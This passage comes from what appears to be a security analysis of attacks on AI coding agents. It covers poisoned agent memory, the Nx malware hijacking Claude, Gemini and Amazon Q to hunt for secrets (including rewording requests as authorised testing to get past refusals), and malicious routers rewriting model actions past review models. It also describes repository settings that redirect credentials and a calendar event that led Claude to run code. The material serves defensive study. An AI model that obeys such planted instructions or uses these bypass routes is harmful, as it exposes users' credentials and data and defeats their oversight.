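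False memories also have less effect when an agent does varied work and already has other memories. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents running GPT-5.6 Luna a single piece of malicious text and followed them through many later tasks, using five memory systems. When all the tasks belonged to one field, such as banking, and the researchers had tuned the text to each system, the agents carried out the attacker's goal in 9% to 46% of later tasks. When the tasks came from several fields and the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, they did so in 0% to 5%, mostly because the systems retrieved the text less often. With one system, though, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs.

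Whether a memory written by malware fades matters more after someone has removed the malware but left the agent's memory in place, because until then the malware can write it again.

### Persistence in a text file

A planted memory can outlast the program that wrote it. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this with Claude Code, which stores its memory in text files in the user's home directory and project folders. They used a software package whose install script changed those files. The version of Claude Code they tested loaded the first 200 lines of each file into the system prompt, so the model treated the attacker's text as instructions from the user.

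The ability to persist was nothing new, because the install script was already running as the user and could have stayed on the computer in other ways, such as by scheduling itself to run every day. But security software looks mainly for programs, so someone who removes the package and scans the laptop could easily miss a false sentence in a memory file.

Notebookcheck reports that TrapDoor, malware that spread through hundreds of software package versions in May 2026, installed scheduled tasks and background services and also planted instruction files for coding agents in code repositories. This suggests that its developers saw some value in the instruction files, though perhaps not much, since adding them took little effort. An instruction file in a shared repository may also reach colleagues who never installed the package, but malicious code placed there may reach them too.

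After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, according to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Anthropic made this change even though Cisco's attack, like ToolJack, began with a program running as the user. The change reduces the authority of a false memory but doesn't prevent malware from writing one.

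### The Nx attack

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), an install script in these versions collected cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys, and tokens for GitHub and the npm package registry. It also looked for three AI command-line tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and used any it found to search the computer for more files to steal. The malware then uploaded the stolen data to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

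The best-known figures, 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer systems, come from GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025). The second figure actually counts repositories containing at least one secret. Some victims ran the malicious package several times and had several repositories, so the credentials probably came from somewhat fewer than 1,079 computers. The whole attack was larger, since Wiz found that more than 1,700 users had secrets published.

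Neither total measures what the AI tools contributed, because the ordinary part of the script took tokens and environment variables without using a model. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* separates the two parts in a sample of more than a thousand cases.

The AI search failed at several points. About half the victims had none of the three tools installed, and some installed tools didn't work because of missing credit or faulty settings. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because by default it could search only its current working folder. In many other cases the tools searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers rewrote their instructions twice during the attack. One new version presented the search as authorised security testing and led to more refusals.

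The AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian found a similar rate by another method, with 95 of 366 targeted systems producing the list of files the malware had asked for. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the malware uploaded as a result of the AI search. The attack exposed more than 2,000 verified secrets in total, so the AI search accounts for less than 5% of them if the two counts are comparable.

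Even this small share may overstate the added harm, because an ordinary script can also search for files by name. Wiz thinks using AI makes an attack more flexible and more likely to avoid detection, but also gives it more ways to fail. However, most of the secrets the AI search found were for AI services and cloud platforms. Some of the AI keys were probably on those computers only because their owners used AI tools, so losing those keys counts as added harm.

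The most damaging stage came two days later and didn't involve an agent. The attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 such repositories, containing 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were still valid. Wiz counted fewer repositories, more than 6,700, but also found thousands of valid credentials in them. Almost 80% of the GitHub tokens from the first stage still worked on the evening of 29 August. After GitHub revoked them in bulk, about 5% still worked.

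The Nx attack is therefore the best evidence for the vendors' claim. The attackers could use the agents on hundreds of machines and gained very little from them that they couldn't have taken directly. But today's agents are far better at long computer tasks than those of August 2025, so a similar search might find much more if the agent complied.

Defending against such malware may be worthwhile even if the agent adds little harm. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) traces the Nx thefts to tokens and keys that any local program could read, which would have been a problem without AI. The paper still includes malicious code running as the user in its threat model for agents, because agents work with the same tokens. Keeping those tokens out of the malware's reach would have prevented far more harm in the Nx attack than stopping the malware from using Claude.

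## Who counts as controlling the machine when an endpoint is redirected

The attackers in the ToolJack and Nx cases could already run programs on the victim's computer, which is why Anthropic declined to treat ToolJack as a vulnerability. It is less clear whether that exclusion covers an attacker who changes only the agent's endpoint. This attacker may never run a program on the computer and may only have merged a settings file into a code repository. If the agent uses that file, the attacker receives the user's login and can control what the agent does next.

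### Why agents have configurable endpoints

Many companies run a gateway, a server between their employees' agents and the model provider. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway*, Claude Code logs in to the gateway with a credential from the employer instead of the employee's own Claude login. Other developers use a router, a service that gives one agent access to models from many providers. They do this to manage keys, reduce costs and have a fallback when a provider fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). One router, OpenRouter, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

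Encryption in transit doesn't hide anything from a router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read the prompt, the reply, and every tool's input and output. The agent can't tell whether the reply it receives is the provider's or a substitute.

An attacker who redirects an agent to their own server gets the same position as an operator the user chose. They receive the login and the content of each request, which for a coding agent can include source files, command output and any passwords in them. They can also answer in the model's place, which is probably the most dangerous power.

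### Answering in the model's place

Fu and colleagues write a model's reply as

r = ⟨r_txt, r_act⟩

where r_txt is the explanation the user reads and r_act is the action the client should carry out. The provider produces r, but the client receives r̃, the version that the router passes on, and carries out the action in r̃. A dishonest router can change the action and leave the explanation alone.

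Unlike a prompt injection attacker, who has to persuade the model, a dishonest router can write the command into the model's reply. Refusals like Claude's in the ToolJack tests wouldn't help against this.

Fu and colleagues wrote 400 harmful actions, such as stealing private data or installing a malicious package. They inserted the actions one at a time into recorded sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real programming tasks, which gave 1,200 attempts for each configuration. None of the four agents blocked any of the harmful actions in any of the ten permission modes tested.

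Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through a prompt to the model, which the attacker had bypassed. Other modes use a second model to review each action, but those review requests went through the same router, so the attacker could tamper with them too.

The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because they wanted to measure automatic decisions. The 0% figure therefore doesn't show that a careful user would approve the same actions. But the user would have little information to judge by, because the attacker can rewrite the explanation to match the harmful action. Most of the requested work also still gets done. With Claude Code running on four models, the share of tasks completed fell by 1 to 7 percentage points.

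Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code. One was an allowlist of permitted web domains and software packages. The other was a reviewing model that the client contacted directly, not through the router. The table shows how many harmful actions each defence stopped, using the best of four reviewing models for each kind of change:

| How the attacker changed the reply | Allowlist | Best reviewing model |
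|---|---|---|
| Replaced the whole reply | 35% | 64% |
| Added an action and left the rest | 44% | 51% |
| Added an action and rewrote the explanation to match | 31% | 52% |
| Regenerated the reply so that the action blended in | 31% | 51% |

Between 9% and 53% of the actions the reviewers blocked were harmless, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that only the provider can close the gap, by giving clients a way to check that a reply is the one the model produced.

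Some routers already attack their customers. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine of them inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait in their own traffic, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet. The sample came from online marketplaces and public communities, so the 2% rate of code insertion is weak evidence about gateways that companies run for themselves.

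Short tests can miss such tampering. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes one router that began tampering only after 50 requests and another that targeted sessions that ran commands without approval. Such sessions seem common among users of cheap routers. When Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, other people's traffic soon passed through them, including 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of these, the agent was acting without asking for approval.

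### A key that left before the trust prompt

The users in these studies had at least chosen a router. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) show in *Caught in the Hook* how a stranger could make that choice for them. Working for the security firm Check Point, they found three flaws in Claude Code. To exploit each one, an attacker only had to put configuration files in a repository that the victim downloaded and opened.

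| What the repository could do | Reported | Fixed | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands at startup, once the user had trusted the folder, without asking again | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning |
| Approve its own tool servers, which started before the user could answer the trust prompt | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No server starts before the user approves |
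| Send requests and the user's API key to another address before the user answered the trust prompt | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests before the user answers |

The first flaw involved the prompt's wording that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". This led the researchers to expect another question before anything ran, but a command from the repository opened the Calculator app as soon as they accepted.

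Researchers found the third flaw while watching Claude Code's traffic through their own proxy. Before they answered the trust prompt, the client had sent several requests containing file names from the repository, recent commit messages and the full API key. An attacker's server at the proxy's address would have received them all.

This flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21852, with a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10. MITRE's entry, *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), covers versions before 2.0.65 and describes a network attack that requires no privileges on the victim's computer. By that description, an attacker who writes a malicious repository is an outsider, not someone who already controls the machine.

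The score may understate the harm because it includes no effect on other systems. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could expose a whole team's files, because several API keys can share an Anthropic workspace and files belong to the workspace rather than to any one key. Anthropic doesn't let customers download files that a developer has uploaded, but the researchers used the key to have Claude make a copy, which they could download. A thief could also delete the team's files or use up its credit. When the entry appeared in January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

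### Redirection in a folder the user has trusted

Anthropic's fix made Claude Code wait for the user to answer the trust prompt before sending any request. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) reports that, once the user had answered, Claude Code still used the address set in the repository.

Backslash planted a recognisable fake token on a test machine, ran an ordinary command and checked what arrived at a server it controlled. All six versions of Claude Code it tested between 8 and 27 July 2026, from 2.1.152 to 2.1.220, sent the token to the substitute address. When the researchers removed only the file that held the sign-in credential, no token arrived.

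To isolate the repository's role, the researchers ran version 2.1.220 interactively in a trusted folder and set the address only in the shared settings file. Three requests reached their server with the credential attached. A control run with the address set in the shell produced identical requests, so the session was otherwise working normally.

The user may have granted that trust long ago and for a different folder. Claude Code records trust by location and treats a folder as trusted if the user has ever trusted any folder above it. On Backslash's machine, the home directory was trusted, so every repository inside it opened without a prompt. Claude Code doesn't record what the settings contained when the user agreed. A colleague could therefore merge a new address into a repository the user trusted a month earlier, and the user would receive it in the next routine update. Because running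 sessions pick up such changes, the redirection might take effect in the middle of a task. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, the settings file also takes precedence over an address the user has set in their own shell.

Claude Code shows no trust prompt in scripted mode, where another program starts it and nobody is there to answer questions. In an isolated container, Backslash Security placed the same settings file in a folder where Claude Code had never been run, and Claude Code still sent the credential to the substitute address.

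This matters most in automated pipelines, where an agent may review a proposed change before any colleague has read it. *GitInject* (2026) tested three such agents, based on Gemini, Codex and Claude. All three loaded instruction files from the repository as if they came from the operator, before looking at the change. Attackers could use those files to extract credentials or get the agent to approve a bad change. The attacks used written instructions rather than a changed address, but they show that a stranger who proposes a change can sometimes supply the agent's configuration.

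### What the leaked token permits

Most people's credentials come from signing in to Claude Code and carry five permissions. Judging by their names, four of these let the holder make model requests as the user, read the account profile, upload files and open Claude Code sessions. The fifth concerns MCP servers, and Backslash found no documentation that explains it. The credential can't create new API keys, so stealing it does not amount to taking over the account.

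Backslash read this list from the credential but never used a captured credential, so it didn't confirm what Anthropic's servers would accept. It also didn't measure how long the token lasts. The narrower token for unattended scripts was tested live, and Anthropic's server blocked it from managing the account's keys.

The token's permissions cover only what a thief can do with it elsewhere. While the redirection lasts, the attacker can also answer as the model, which may be more valuable than the token. Backslash explains that an attacker's server can reply like the real one, but didn't test harmful actions. Fu and colleagues tested them using a router instead of a redirected address. In both cases the client receives replies from an untrusted server, so their results probably apply to redirection too.

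### Where the two sides agree

Anthropic rated Backslash's report "Informative", as it did ToolJack. Its explanation concerned one of the two ways to change the address, setting an environment variable in the user's shell. Anthropic argued that command-line programs are supposed to take settings from the shell, so Claude Code was behaving correctly, and that an attacker able to set variables there already has control of the machine. Backslash agrees that this isn't a vulnerability. Someone who can edit a shell's startup file can usually make the shell run any command.

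Backslash disagrees with Anthropic about the shared settings file. It argues that the attacker needs no access to the laptop, and that a user who once trusted a folder hasn't agreed to everything that later appears in it. Backslash raised this point with Anthropic separately and had not received an answer when it published on 2 August.

The two routes can overlap. Backslash counts the definition of a development container, a prepackaged working environment, as part of the shell route. Teams often keep that definition in the repository, so a contributor may be able to set the variable without access to anyone's laptop. The distinction therefore depends on who can write the value, not where the agent reads it.

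Anthropic could defend the file route with a stronger argument than the one it gave. It fixed the first flaw Check Point reported by adding a clearer warning, and Claude Code still runs startup commands from a trusted project's settings by default. So a contributor who can merge a new endpoint address can usually merge a command instead, and that command could copy the user's files directly. If so, redirection adds little to what that contributor can already do.

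This argument is largely right, but it has gaps:

- Some employers allow only startup commands that they have approved, so a contributor to one of their repositories may be able to change the address and not run anything.
- Redirection should also work when the operating system's credential store protects the login, because Claude Code retrieves the login and sends it. (Backslash tested with a login stored in a file.)
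- Reviewers may be less suspicious of an address than of a command. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that developers tend to regard configuration files as harmless metadata and rarely check them as closely as code.

The argument also changes the grounds for exclusion. A contributor who can run commands only because Claude Code acts on the repository's contents didn't control the machine beforehand. Without the agent, they would have had to wait for the victim to build or run the project's code. Many developers do that anyway, so for them the agent adds little harm. It adds much more for someone who opens a repository only to read it or to have Claude explain it.

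### Changes since the report

Anthropic has since given employers a way to block both routes. From version 2.1.285, an administrator can list the services through which a computer may reach Claude. According to Anthropic, if the list permits custom endpoints, Claude Code accepts only an address that the administrator has also set. It checks at startup, at login and the next time the session contacts the service, so it should refuse an address from a merged settings file. The list doesn't cover proxy or certificate settings, which administrators have to fix separately. It also doesn't protect people whose computers have no administrator policy.

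Anthropic's release notes (2026) list smaller changes. Since 3 November, the monitoring data that companies can collect from Claude Code has shown whether a session uses a custom endpoint, which could help an employer notice a redirection. On 6 November, Anthropic stopped project files from switching one of Claude Code's automatic safety checks back on after the user had switched it off. None of the changes listed between 30 October and 10 November stops a committed file from setting the endpoint. Anthropic does make exceptions for a few variables in settings files, so Backslash's July result may or may not still hold in later versions.

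In August, Anthropic fixed a leak in the opposite direction, in which Claude Code sent Anthropic keys for other companies' gateways along with usage data. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists the fix under security and summarises the new rule that credentials go only to the host they belong to. The same rule would prevent most of what Backslash found if it were applied to the user's Claude login, but the entry concerns only usage data.

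Backslash mentions a comparable gap in Cursor that another report disclosed. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Anthropic models break when Override OpenAI BaseUrl is set*, a custom address applied to all of the user's API keys, including those for other providers.

### A calendar event that ran code

A repository contributor can change a setting. In February 2026, LayerX described an attacker with even less access, who could only write a calendar entry.

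LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack involving Claude Desktop Extensions, which are tool servers that people install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. Unlike browser extensions, they run outside any sandbox and can read files and run commands on the computer. The victim had connected Claude to Google Calendar and to a tool that runs commands, and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run some code, and Claude did so without asking for confirmation.

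LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counted 50 affected extensions with more than 10,000 active users. LayerX describes one scenario and gives no success rate, so it showed that the attack can work but not how often. The victim's vague request may also have helped the attack, since Claude could read it as permission to act on whatever it found.

Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the company's defence was that users choose which servers to install and what to permit. Anthropic didn't claim that the attacker controlled the machine, which would have been hard to defend because the attacker had only written a calendar event. A spokesperson added that the victim must have intentionally installed these tools and allowed them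 to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends treating them with the same caution as any third-party software.

By contrast, Google's Chromium rules for AI features treat text from a web page as a possible security issue if it makes a feature take unintended actions. LayerX's calendar event is also text from an outside source. However, Chrome's assistant is a different product, and its users haven't installed a tool meant to run commands.

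Seen together, the cases show how much depends on what the user had agreed to:

| Case | What the attacker supplied | What the user had agreed to | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, address | A settings file in a repository | Nothing yet | Repaired it and published an advisory |
| Backslash, trusted folder | A settings file, possibly added later | Trusting that folder or one above it | Rated the report "Informative" |
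| Backslash, scripted mode | A settings file in a repository | No prompt appears | Same report and rating |
| Backslash, shell | A variable in the user's environment | Nothing about the address | Working as intended |
| LayerX | A calendar event | Installing the tools and letting them run without prompts | Outside the threat model |

In Check Point's case and Backslash's trusted folder, the attacker supplied the same kind of file and got the same kind of access. The main difference was that the user had accepted a prompt in Backslash's case. So for these attacks, the boundary Anthropic defends is the user's consent, which "control of the machine" describes poorly.

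### What consent to a folder covers

Consent is a reasonable boundary if people know what they are agreeing to. Backslash points out that Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust the code in a folder, but not that they want to send a login to an address set in that folder.

The rule for trusted folders, as Backslash describes it, depends only on the location p:

T(p) = 1 if the user has accepted p or any folder that contains p

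A stricter rule would also depend on the settings s that were in the folder when the user agreed:

T(p, s) = 1 only if the user has accepted p with settings s

Under the stricter rule, a merged change to the settings would bring the prompt back. But projects change their settings often, and people who see a prompt every day tend to accept it without reading it. Backslash therefore proposes a narrower prompt that would appear only when a credential is about to go to an unusual address, and would show that address. This wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the user's environment, but other users would see that something had changed.

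Researchers have also begun to treat the period after consent as a separate setting for attacks. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) assumes that the developer has already allowed the agent to use some tools without asking, and that the attacker can only write or rename files in the repository. Backslash's contributor fits this threat model well. A test that ends when the user accepts the prompt would miss such attacks.

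In scripted mode nobody can answer a question, so the agent needs a safe default. Claude Code has one for some settings. Anthropic explains that if a repository names a new source of plugins and nobody has trusted the folder, Claude Code ignores the entry, including in scripted mode. Even a trusted repository can't remap the user's keystrokes or send cloud sessions to a self-hosted environment the user didn't choose.

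Treating the endpoint the same way would probably inconvenience few people. Anthropic's gateway instructions suggest putting the address in a personal settings file or having an administrator distribute it. The desktop app already ignores gateway addresses in project settings and accepts them only from an administrator. Any teams that rely on a shared file for the address could move it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the flaws Check Point reported. The exposure recurs because current agents store their configuration in files, but a single developer can remove it by making the agent ask for confirmation before applying what a repository supplies.

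### What consent to an extension covers

Anthropic's defence is stronger in LayerX's case than in Backslash's. A prompt before each command would have given the victim a chance to stop the attack, and by Anthropic's account the victim had turned that prompt off. Users can also be expected to know whether a tool they install runs commands.

But the comparison with third-party software is limited, because a conventional program for running commands doesn't take them from calendar invitations. The user had agreed to let Claude read the calendar and run commands, but not necessarily to let anyone who can add a calendar event choose those commands. LayerX argues that Claude should need explicit consent, at least once, before it passes calendar data to a tool that can run commands.

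Asking about every combination of tools would be impractical, since 10 tools form 90 ordered pairs, but most pairs are harmless. If *a* tools read text from outsiders and *b* tools can run commands, only *a* × *b* pairs need a question. Four such readers and one command tool would therefore require four questions. Tracking the data is harder, because text from a calendar, for example, stays in the conversation and can influence a command many steps later.

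According to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, Anthropic did not add such limits because the extensions are supposed to work together freely and a restriction would make Claude less useful. In the same article, Udo Schneider of Trend Micro cites a rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of four capabilities at a time: communicating with the outside, reading sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information long-term. Schneider accepts that people may knowingly exceed this limit, but thinks many do so without considering the risk. A tool that runs commands can supply several of these capabilities at once, so a user could exceed the limit by installing a single extension.

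One user's consent also doesn't cover other people whose data is at risk. The developer in Check Point's tests could lose files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace, and a command that Claude runs on a work laptop can reach the employer's data. An employer can restrict endpoints and extensions for everyone in advance. Without such a policy, one employee decides for the whole team when answering a prompt.

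## What can still be protected on a compromised device

A consent prompt is of little use if malware on the device can answer it. Defences can still help if they rely on keys that malware can't copy, as Chrome's device-bound sessions do, or if they put decisions somewhere malware can't reach.

### How Chrome binds a session to a device

W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, describes how to tie a session to a private key that stays on one device. On Windows, Chrome keeps this key in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. On a Mac, it uses the Secure Enclave, Apple's equivalent.

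Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, sets out the steps for website developers:

1. The user logs in. The website sends an ordinary long-lived cookie and invites the browser to register a key.
2. Chrome creates a private key and a matching public key in the secure hardware. It sends the public key to the website, which links it to the session.
3. The website replaces the long-lived cookie with a short-lived one, which lasts 10 minutes in Rubery's example.
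4. When that cookie expires, Chrome pauses the user's next request and contacts the website's refresh address. The website replies with a challenge, a fresh value that nobody could have signed in advance.
5. Chrome signs the challenge with the private key. The website checks the signature and issues another short-lived cookie, and Chrome sends the paused request.

An infostealer can copy the cookie but not the key, so the copy stops working when the cookie expires. This reduces T, the time until a stolen login expires, in the earlier estimate of harm, H = h₀ + r × min(T, D). Rubery's example replaces a 30-day cookie with a 10-minute one, which divides T by 4,320. If the theft happens at a random moment, the copy works for another five minutes on average. Criminals often sell or use stolen logins days or months later, when such a cookie would be worthless. The immediate harm, h₀, may not change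 much.

Chrome renews the session by itself, so DBSC doesn't interrupt an agent that works overnight.

### The 2026 rollout

Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives Chrome 145 as the first version with DBSC, while Ackerman and colleagues give 146. The difference may only reflect a gradual rollout. In late May, Google announced that DBSC was on by default for Workspace customers and personal Google accounts, with no setting for users to change. Helme, in *device bound session credentials lands in chrome on macos*, reports that the Mac rollout began with Chrome 147 and is also gradual. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, notes that Edge lists DBSC in version 147, Apple has announced nothing for Safari, and Mozilla's position is negative.

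Websites have to support DBSC too. Report URI, a security-monitoring service for websites, has offered it at every login since 1 September. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, found that 67.7% of the service's active sessions were using it three weeks later, while the rest still had ordinary cookies. Most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. Zorz (2026), in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*, describes a slower start at Vercel, a web hosting company that had to resolve many special cases for connected apps.

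Google's evidence that DBSC works is one sentence from Ackerman and colleagues, who observed "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions. They give no figure and don't describe the comparison. Protected sessions run on devices with secure hardware and a recent version of Chrome, and those devices might have had fewer thefts even without DBSC.

Google may have better data. Helme couldn't get DBSC to work on a Mac because Google had assigned that copy of Chrome to a control group, with the necessary key service switched off. Comparing theft between the control group and other Mac users would give a much more reliable estimate.

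### What DBSC leaves open

Malware that stays on the laptop can keep using the session without copying the key. According to W3C's draft of Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), any program running as the user will probably still be able to have the hardware sign for it. The malware could also send requests through the browser. DBSC forces the attacker to work from the victim's device, so the attacker should lose the session when someone removes the malware. W3C also expects local attacks to be easier to detect, though that may be less true on a device where an agent works all night.

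Malware already present when the user signs in is a greater problem because it can interfere with the browser during registration and link the session to a key the attacker controls. The website can't easily tell, because Chrome deliberately sends it no evidence about where the key is stored. Ackerman and colleagues explain that this prevents websites from using DBSC to track people. A user who signs in again before removing malware may therefore give the attacker a lasting session.

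Some malware could create such a session without waiting for the user. Many websites let people log in through another company, which often doesn't ask for a password if the user is already signed in. Malware could quietly log in this way and register its own key with the website. W3C's draft proposes that the website accept only the key from the user's original session, and Google is working on this.

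DBSC also falls back to ordinary cookies in several situations. If a device has no secure hardware, the user keeps the long-lived cookie. Rubery suggests that websites may want to keep a long-lived cookie alongside the short-lived one even on supported devices, to prevent unnecessary logouts when the chip is busy or the refresh address is unreachable. If a website accepts the long-lived cookie alone for anything important, a thief can copy that cookie and use it without the key, so Rubery recommends requiring the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations.

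Mistakes on the server can have the same effect. Helme, in *everything i learned shipping device bound session credentials*, describes two faults at Report URI that silently turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones. In one, the browser registered its key while loading the user's account page. The server stored all session data as a single block, so saving the page's data erased the new key, though the logs still showed a successful registration. In the other, the server treated a damaged key record as if no key existed.

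The server also made the opposite mistake, treating legitimate requests as theft and logging people out. In one case, a request left the browser 205 milliseconds into a cookie refresh that took 1,235 milliseconds, so it carried the old cookie and the server ended the session. Developers rarely saw the fault on their own machines, where a refresh takes only a few milliseconds.

### Agents that log in without a browser

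DBSC protects browser cookies, so it helps an agent that works in Chrome. Command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex store OAuth tokens instead. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, pairs DBSC with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which binds an OAuth token to a key. Vercel is adding DPoP to its command-line tool.

The benefit depends on where the software keeps the key. If it is in an ordinary file next to the token, an infostealer can take both.

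Secure hardware can prevent keys from being copied, but it can't verify who wants a signature or why. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) let agents sign documents and code with keys held in hardware. Nobody could copy the keys, but a malicious instruction in something the agent read could still lead it to request a signature. The hardware would then be a confused deputy, using its authority on an attacker's behalf.

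The defense is to decide as much as possible before the agent reads anything. If a person has already approved a document, the system records its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and refuses to sign anything with a different hash. If the agent has yet to write the document, a person has to approve the signature later. With these and other checks, the success rate of injections fell from 18.1% to 0% in 144 tests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

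The system also used a language model to check whether each request matched the user's intent. This check failed in all 60 trials in which a substitute document had a plausible name, so Sambrook and Sovio don't rely on it for their guarantee.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposes a more general design, the Agent Authenticator, for agents that use online services. It uses ideas from passkeys, which keep a separate key for each website and let the browser, rather than the user, identify the website. Passkeys don't suit agents because a person has to confirm each use.

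The design separates three programs. The agent includes the model and everything it starts, and the other two programs don't trust it. The runtime launches the agent and handles its network connections. The authenticator runs with separate privileges and controls the keys, which stay in secure hardware.

Suppose an agent is about to open a pull request on GitHub. The runtime reads GitHub's address from the encrypted connection, so the model can't choose which service receives the login. The authenticator checks that the user has permitted the action, then signs a statement containing the address, a challenge from GitHub, the action and a counter. GitHub verifies the statement and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

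This design would prevent much of the harm from a redirected endpoint. If a repository's settings file sent the agent to a stranger's server, the agent would have no key for that address, so it would have no login to leak. The server could still try to answer in the model's place, because the design authenticates the agent to the service but doesn't check the model's replies.

The user sets the limits in a mandate, a statement signed with the user's passkey. A mandate might let an agent work on one repository until Friday but require fresh approval before it publishes a package. The token Backslash Security tried to use to manage account keys was similarly narrow, and Anthropic's server blocked the attempt. With a mandate, though, the user can choose the limits for each agent. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second agent's mandate can be no broader than the first.

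A service can also require a minimum assurance level, which describes how well the device protects the key:

| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's credential store without separate hardware, or in a cloud provider's identity system |
| AL2 | In secure hardware, with the computer's other software not isolated |
| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code |

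Ganesan expects laptops to reach AL2 and some cloud systems to reach AL3. A laptop at AL2 can still have malware on it, because the level describes only how the key is protected.

Protection against same-user malware depends largely on whether the authenticator can identify the agent. The authenticator signs only for programs it started itself, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. On Windows, malware might make its requests from inside the agent. The service would then receive a valid signature for anything the mandate allows without fresh approval.

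Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator or kernel access to a developer's machine, physical attacks on the hardware, a compromised company login system, and people who knowingly approve harmful actions. The paper describes no full implementation and gives no measurements.

It compares the design with past attacks and concludes that the design would have blocked the Nx thefts because the malware would have found no credentials on disk. That would be true only if developers had also moved the tokens and keys their agents didn't use off the disk and into the authenticator.

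### Why approval needs a second device

Malware that controls the user's screen can show a harmless request, send a harmful one and click the approval button. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, prove that no protocol can prevent this if everything between the person and the service passes through a compromised computer. The computer sees whatever the service sends the person and can send back whatever the person could, so it can forge an approval even if the person refuses. A password typed on that computer doesn't help for long, because the malware can record it.

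The researchers then add a trusted device, such as a phone. If H is the human, S the service and T the trusted device, a secure protocol exists exactly when

(T→H is private or H→T is genuine) and (S→T is private or T→S is genuine)

The computer can't read messages on a private channel or forge them on a genuine one. So the phone must either show the user something secret or accept input that the computer can't imitate, such as a button press. The phone also needs a private or genuine channel to the service.

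Ordinary authenticator apps are usually vulnerable during set-up, when the service sends the app a shared secret that a compromised computer may be able to read. The researchers instead use attestation, in which the device's manufacturer or operating-system vendor vouches that the device itself created the key. Chrome's DBSC deliberately omits this evidence to protect users from tracking, which makes it harder to protect a login set up on an infected device.

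An emailed code may provide no protection if an agent can read the owner's email. Circle, which offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, emailed the account owner a code before raising an agent's spending limit. It has since warned customers not to give agents that use its wallets access to their email.

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger hardware wallets. Online services need changes to use it because they have to check the approval. Protecting local files this way would require an isolated service on the laptop, since malware running as the user could otherwise open the files without approval.

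### What the second device has to show

Approving an action on a phone helps little if the phone displays a misleading description of it. Irshad and colleagues blame misleading descriptions for the failure of many approval prompts, whose text comes from the model or from a web page. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly that action.

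The system puts a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway turns each proposed action into a standard description and sends it to the user's phone. The user approves with a passkey, which signs a hash of the description together with other details. The gateway then carries out the version it stored, so the agent can't substitute a different action after the user approves.

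Kodathala and colleagues tested this with simulated approvers and with 15 language models. When a simulated approver compared the card with the user's task, attacks based on a false description succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the card and 3% if the gateway wrote it. The language models caught 30% of attacks with the agent's text and 98% with the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless but similar-looking actions, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. These figures don't measure how carefully real people would read the card.

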